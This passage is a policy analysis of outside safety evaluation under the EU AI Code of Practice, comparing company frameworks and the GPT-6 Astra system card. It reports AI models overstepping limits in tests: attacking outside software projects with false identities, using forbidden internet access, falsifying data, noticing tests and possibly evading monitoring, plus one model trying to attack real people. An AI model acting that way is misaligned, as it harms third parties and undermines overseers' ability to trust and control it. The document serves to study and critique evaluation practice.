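| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, who may include independent evaluators |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Internal staff run the tests, and external parties do so "as appropriate" |
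| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate" |

These policies don't put the companies in breach of the Code, because the duty to use outside evaluators comes from Appendix 3.5 and applies whatever a company writes in its Framework. Google's phrase "where required" seems to allow for such duties. But the wording affects a company's yearly self-review under Measure 1.3, because a company that has only said it "may" use outside evaluators could use none and have no departure from its Framework to report.

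Mistral, a Signatory, was not among the twelve companies that METR counted in December 2025 as having published safety policies. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should have its Framework, but the public may never see even a summary.

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the Framework it maintains under the Code. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under California law. The summary raises two questions about risk tiers, though the unredacted version may contain more detail.

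Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI's summary sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but none for harmful manipulation, where the company calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than model evaluations before release. This is reasonable, since the risk is hard to test, but the Code requires both. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of the four main risk areas in Google's framework, so at least one competitor thinks it can do more about this risk.

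The other question is whether OpenAI has enough tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the third and highest tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold with almost the same wording, and GPT-6 Astra has met it. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier above the level a model has reached, so OpenAI needs a fourth cyber tier, unless it has already added one to the full Framework.

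### What outsiders tested on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out with the model on 3 September, describes its outside testing in unusual detail. Five outside organisations that evaluated the model appear by name. Four of them did work that fits the Code's specified risks:

| Specified risk | Outside evaluator | Access before release | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
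| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | SecureBio (biology only) | Several versions, including a helpful-only one | 58% on a virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen |
| Cyber offence | Irregular, an AI security laboratory | Closed test environments without public internet | Solved 86 of 226 challenges with real software and hardware; GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 |
| Loss of control | UK AISI | Simulated cyber tests and a simulated AI company | Malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs of one test |
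| Loss of control | Apollo Research | Three days, two of them with the model's reasoning visible | Falsified data in 0.17% of runs; GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36% |
| Harmful manipulation | None of these organisations | – | – |

The fifth, Gray Swan, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages or files could take control of the model. Four private teams, which OpenAI doesn't name, also tried to get past its safeguards and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

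UK AISI's result is the best evidence that outside testing can reveal risky behaviour that a provider's own tests miss. OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra on extremely difficult hacking tasks where it could cheat by attacking a nearby system that was off limits, and it never did. UK AISI then built a simulated hacking task in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. This time the model sometimes attacked outside software projects, for instance by inventing false identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. The model often suspected that it was in a simulation, so UK AISI doesn't know how far the result applies to real systems.

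Outside evaluators sometimes find less than the company does. Irregular saw no successful attack by the model on a target with all its normal protections in place. OpenAI's own experts gave the model up to 64 helper agents and let it work for much longer. The model broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. If OpenAI had relied only on Irregular, it might have placed the model in a lower category.

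OpenAI and SecureBio got similar results on SecureBio's virology questions. OpenAI's run produced a score of 56%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct, and SecureBio's produced 58% with refused questions left out. The similarity is some reassurance that OpenAI ran the test properly, but it doesn't establish whether the questions measure danger well, because both teams used the same kind of test.

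### How much time and access did they get?

Apollo's three days of testing were far short of the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example. Falsified data fell from 36% to 0.17%, but OpenAI reports that Apollo didn't regard the model's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. The testing period was short, and at the highest reasoning setting the model mentioned being tested in half of the samples. UK AISI also ran short of time and could not finish testing how easily people can monitor the model when it works as an agent, although other tests suggested that the model might be able to evade monitoring.

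A year earlier, outside evaluators had worked under similar limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave no outside evaluator more than two to three weeks of continuous access before releasing GPT-5. The evaluators included UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and Microsoft's red team. At least one could use a version without safety filters, and at least one had a helpful-only version. OpenAI says outsiders also tested GPT-5 for deception and on long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

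OpenAI was therefore already doing much of what Appendix 3.5 requires before the Commission could enforce anything, so it is hard to see what the Code has changed, at least for OpenAI. The most obvious improvements would have been more time for evaluators and a test of manipulation, but GPT-6 Astra's evaluators reported neither.

OpenAI may still have complied with the Code. It may have arranged a manipulation test without publishing it or relied on an exemption, and only readers of its Model Report would know.

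### Anthropic and Google

UK AISI also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 for cyber offence, and the model tried to attack real people during the July 2026 evaluation. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, Accenture and METR, though METR's reports on the pace of the company's research can't replace tests of each specified risk.

Google has disclosed less about its outside evaluators. It didn't name the external teams that tested Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025. Mowshowitz found this disappointing and saw no good reason for it. He argues that even if detailed reports take longer, named testers could confirm the basic facts at release and say whether anything had alarmed them.

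Readers who know an evaluator's name can look up who funds it and what it has found before. An anonymous team may be excellent, but readers have only the company's word for it, as with OpenAI's four unnamed red teams. The Code doesn't require companies to publish evaluators' names, so the weakness is in the rules as well as in the companies' practice.

### Are the duties too heavy?

When the final Code came out, the trade association CCIA complained that it still placed a disproportionate burden on providers. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), an account of how the company follows the Code, is friendlier but asks for rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". It cites OpenAI's network of external red teamers and the company's work with UK AISI and CAISI as evidence of outside testing, but doesn't go through the specified risks one by one or say which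 evaluators covered them.

Large developers generally prefer outside assessment to supplement their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members of this industry body use outside assessors "where appropriate". Internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are sufficient, and outsiders may support them at either stage. A company's own staff know the model best and can start testing it long before it is safe to share.

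But the Forum also lists "methodological independence" among the benefits of outside assessment. A company can't provide this itself, however good its staff are. OpenAI has many skilled testers, for example, but with GPT-6 Astra it was UK AISI that thought of the accidental internet connection.

The complaint about delay is more serious. If a company releases a model every 13 weeks, an outside evaluation of 20 business days takes up almost a third of the cycle. But the company could prepare the launch during those four weeks if it gave evaluators a nearly final version, like the version of GPT-6 Astra that Apollo tested. If the final version differed enough to affect the results, the evaluators would have to repeat some of the tests.

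There is little sign that outside evaluation has slowed OpenAI's releases. The company released GPT-6 Astra a month after the Commission's enforcement powers began, and by 22 September it had added information on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the system card. The release timetable seems instead to have limited the evaluations.

Smaller companies could find the duties much harder to meet. OpenAI has worked with some of its testers for years and can afford to pay several at once, so its experience addresses the complaint only for large companies.

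### Do the duties leave too much to the companies?

Other critics think the Code is too weak. The Federation of American Scientists' complaint that companies choose their own assessors also applies to the Code. Brundage and colleagues point out that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains face more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that there is little agreement on how outsiders should assess a model, what they should cover, or how companies should disclose and act on the results. It cites research showing that evaluators who see only a model's answers are likely to miss risks. They may need access to the training data or the model's internal workings, although such access makes the model harder to secure. Existing risk management standards also give little guidance on how to ensure that evaluators are independent.

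Access was a problem even for GPT-6 Astra. Apollo wanted to compare how often different models mention being tested, but it couldn't see the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's direct predecessor, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5.

Anthropic gives METR more access than the Code requires, but its approach has drawn criticism too. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether this approach will produce meaningful oversight. The doubt is reasonable as long as Anthropic decides which evaluators get access and can remove important evidence from a report.

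The best reply is that model evaluation is a young field and needs flexible rules. If the Code had fixed a list of tests in July 2025, companies might still be running those tests after they had stopped being useful for newer models. For GPT-6 Astra alone, OpenAI retired several older tests because they had become too easy or had other flaws. The AI Office can also tighten the requirements without rewriting the Code, as it has begun to do with its criteria for independence.

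This is a good argument for leaving the methods open, but it doesn't justify leaving every decision to the company. The AI Office could expect a written explanation whenever evaluators get fewer than 20 business days or report that they ran out of time. Neither rule would stop evaluation methods from developing, and both would have applied to GPT-6 Astra.

### Do fundamental rights get enough attention?

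Threats to fundamental rights are not among the four specified risks, so companies have more say over whether to include them. During drafting, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that this weakened what they had agreed. Appendix 3.5, on outside evaluation, covers only the systemic risks a company has identified, so a company that never lists discrimination as a systemic risk doesn't need an outsider to test for it.

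The published policies give the critics some support. The summary of OpenAI's Framework names the same four categories of systemic risk that the Code specifies, and the main risk areas in Google DeepMind's framework don't include fundamental rights either. OpenAI's examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Discrimination rarely happens in one such incident. If a model used by thousands of employers slightly underrated applicants with foreign names, it might deny 100,000 people a fair chance at a job without any single event that would count as an incident.

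Defenders of the Code can reply that harm from biased hiring depends heavily on how an employer uses the model. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including hiring tools, and it makes sense to test for bias where employers make the decision. The Code's specified risks are different because a model could contribute to a biological attack whatever product it is in.

This reply is weaker now than it was in 2025 because the July 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. Until then, the rules meant to protect job applicants largely do not apply, and a company can still leave discrimination out of its list of systemic risks. The AI Office could reduce the gap by asking companies how they searched for risks to fundamental rights and why they found none.

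### Does outside assessment protect companies more than people?

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warns that badly designed outside assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The group does not support blind trust in either companies or their assessors. One of its examples is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

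An assessment can protect a company. It may reassure customers or persuade politicians that no further law is necessary, and after an accident the company can point out that independent experts examined the model. If few people read the details, the assessment offers this protection even when the experts had three days and tested only some of the risks.

The Code avoids the worst version of this problem because outside evaluators report test results rather than issue certificates, and the company remains responsible for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Center's warning applies more directly to another proposal it discusses, in which private organisations would certify that models meet certain claims or requirements.

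OpenAI published Apollo's doubts alongside the low rates of misbehaviour, which makes the result much harder to misuse. The Code didn't require this, so a company could lawfully give the public only the favourable figure unless its contract with the evaluator prevented it. The evaluator might then need the company's permission to correct the impression. A rule that anyone who publishes an outside result must also publish the evaluator's own account of the result's limits would be a very small burden.

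### Which predictions of 2025 have held up?

Microsoft predicted in spring 2025 that mandatory outside testing would bring no clear benefit while the science was so new. It was partly right about the science, because experts still disagree on methods and evaluators warn against reading too much into their results. But it was too pessimistic about the benefit, since UK AISI found behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own test had not shown. OpenAI also easily found evaluators for three of the four specified risks.

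CSET suggested in July 2025 that the Safety and Security chapter might indicate which norms would shape global expectations. There are some signs of this. OpenAI uses one public document for both the Code and California law, and American rules now also include outside evaluation. But the idea of outside evaluation didn't start with the Code. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that American guidance in 2024 already called for independent assessors in some circumstances.

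Illinois has also gone further than the EU in one respect. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the relevant section of the law. If companies get used to these audits, they will find it harder to argue in Brussels that outside compliance checks are impractical.

*From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) predicted that the Code's success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. The Commission showed some will by sending formal requests within a month of getting its powers, but its capacity is less certain. GPT-6 Astra would be a good test of both, because the Office can already see from the published record what to ask, namely who tested the model for harmful manipulation and why Apollo got only three days.
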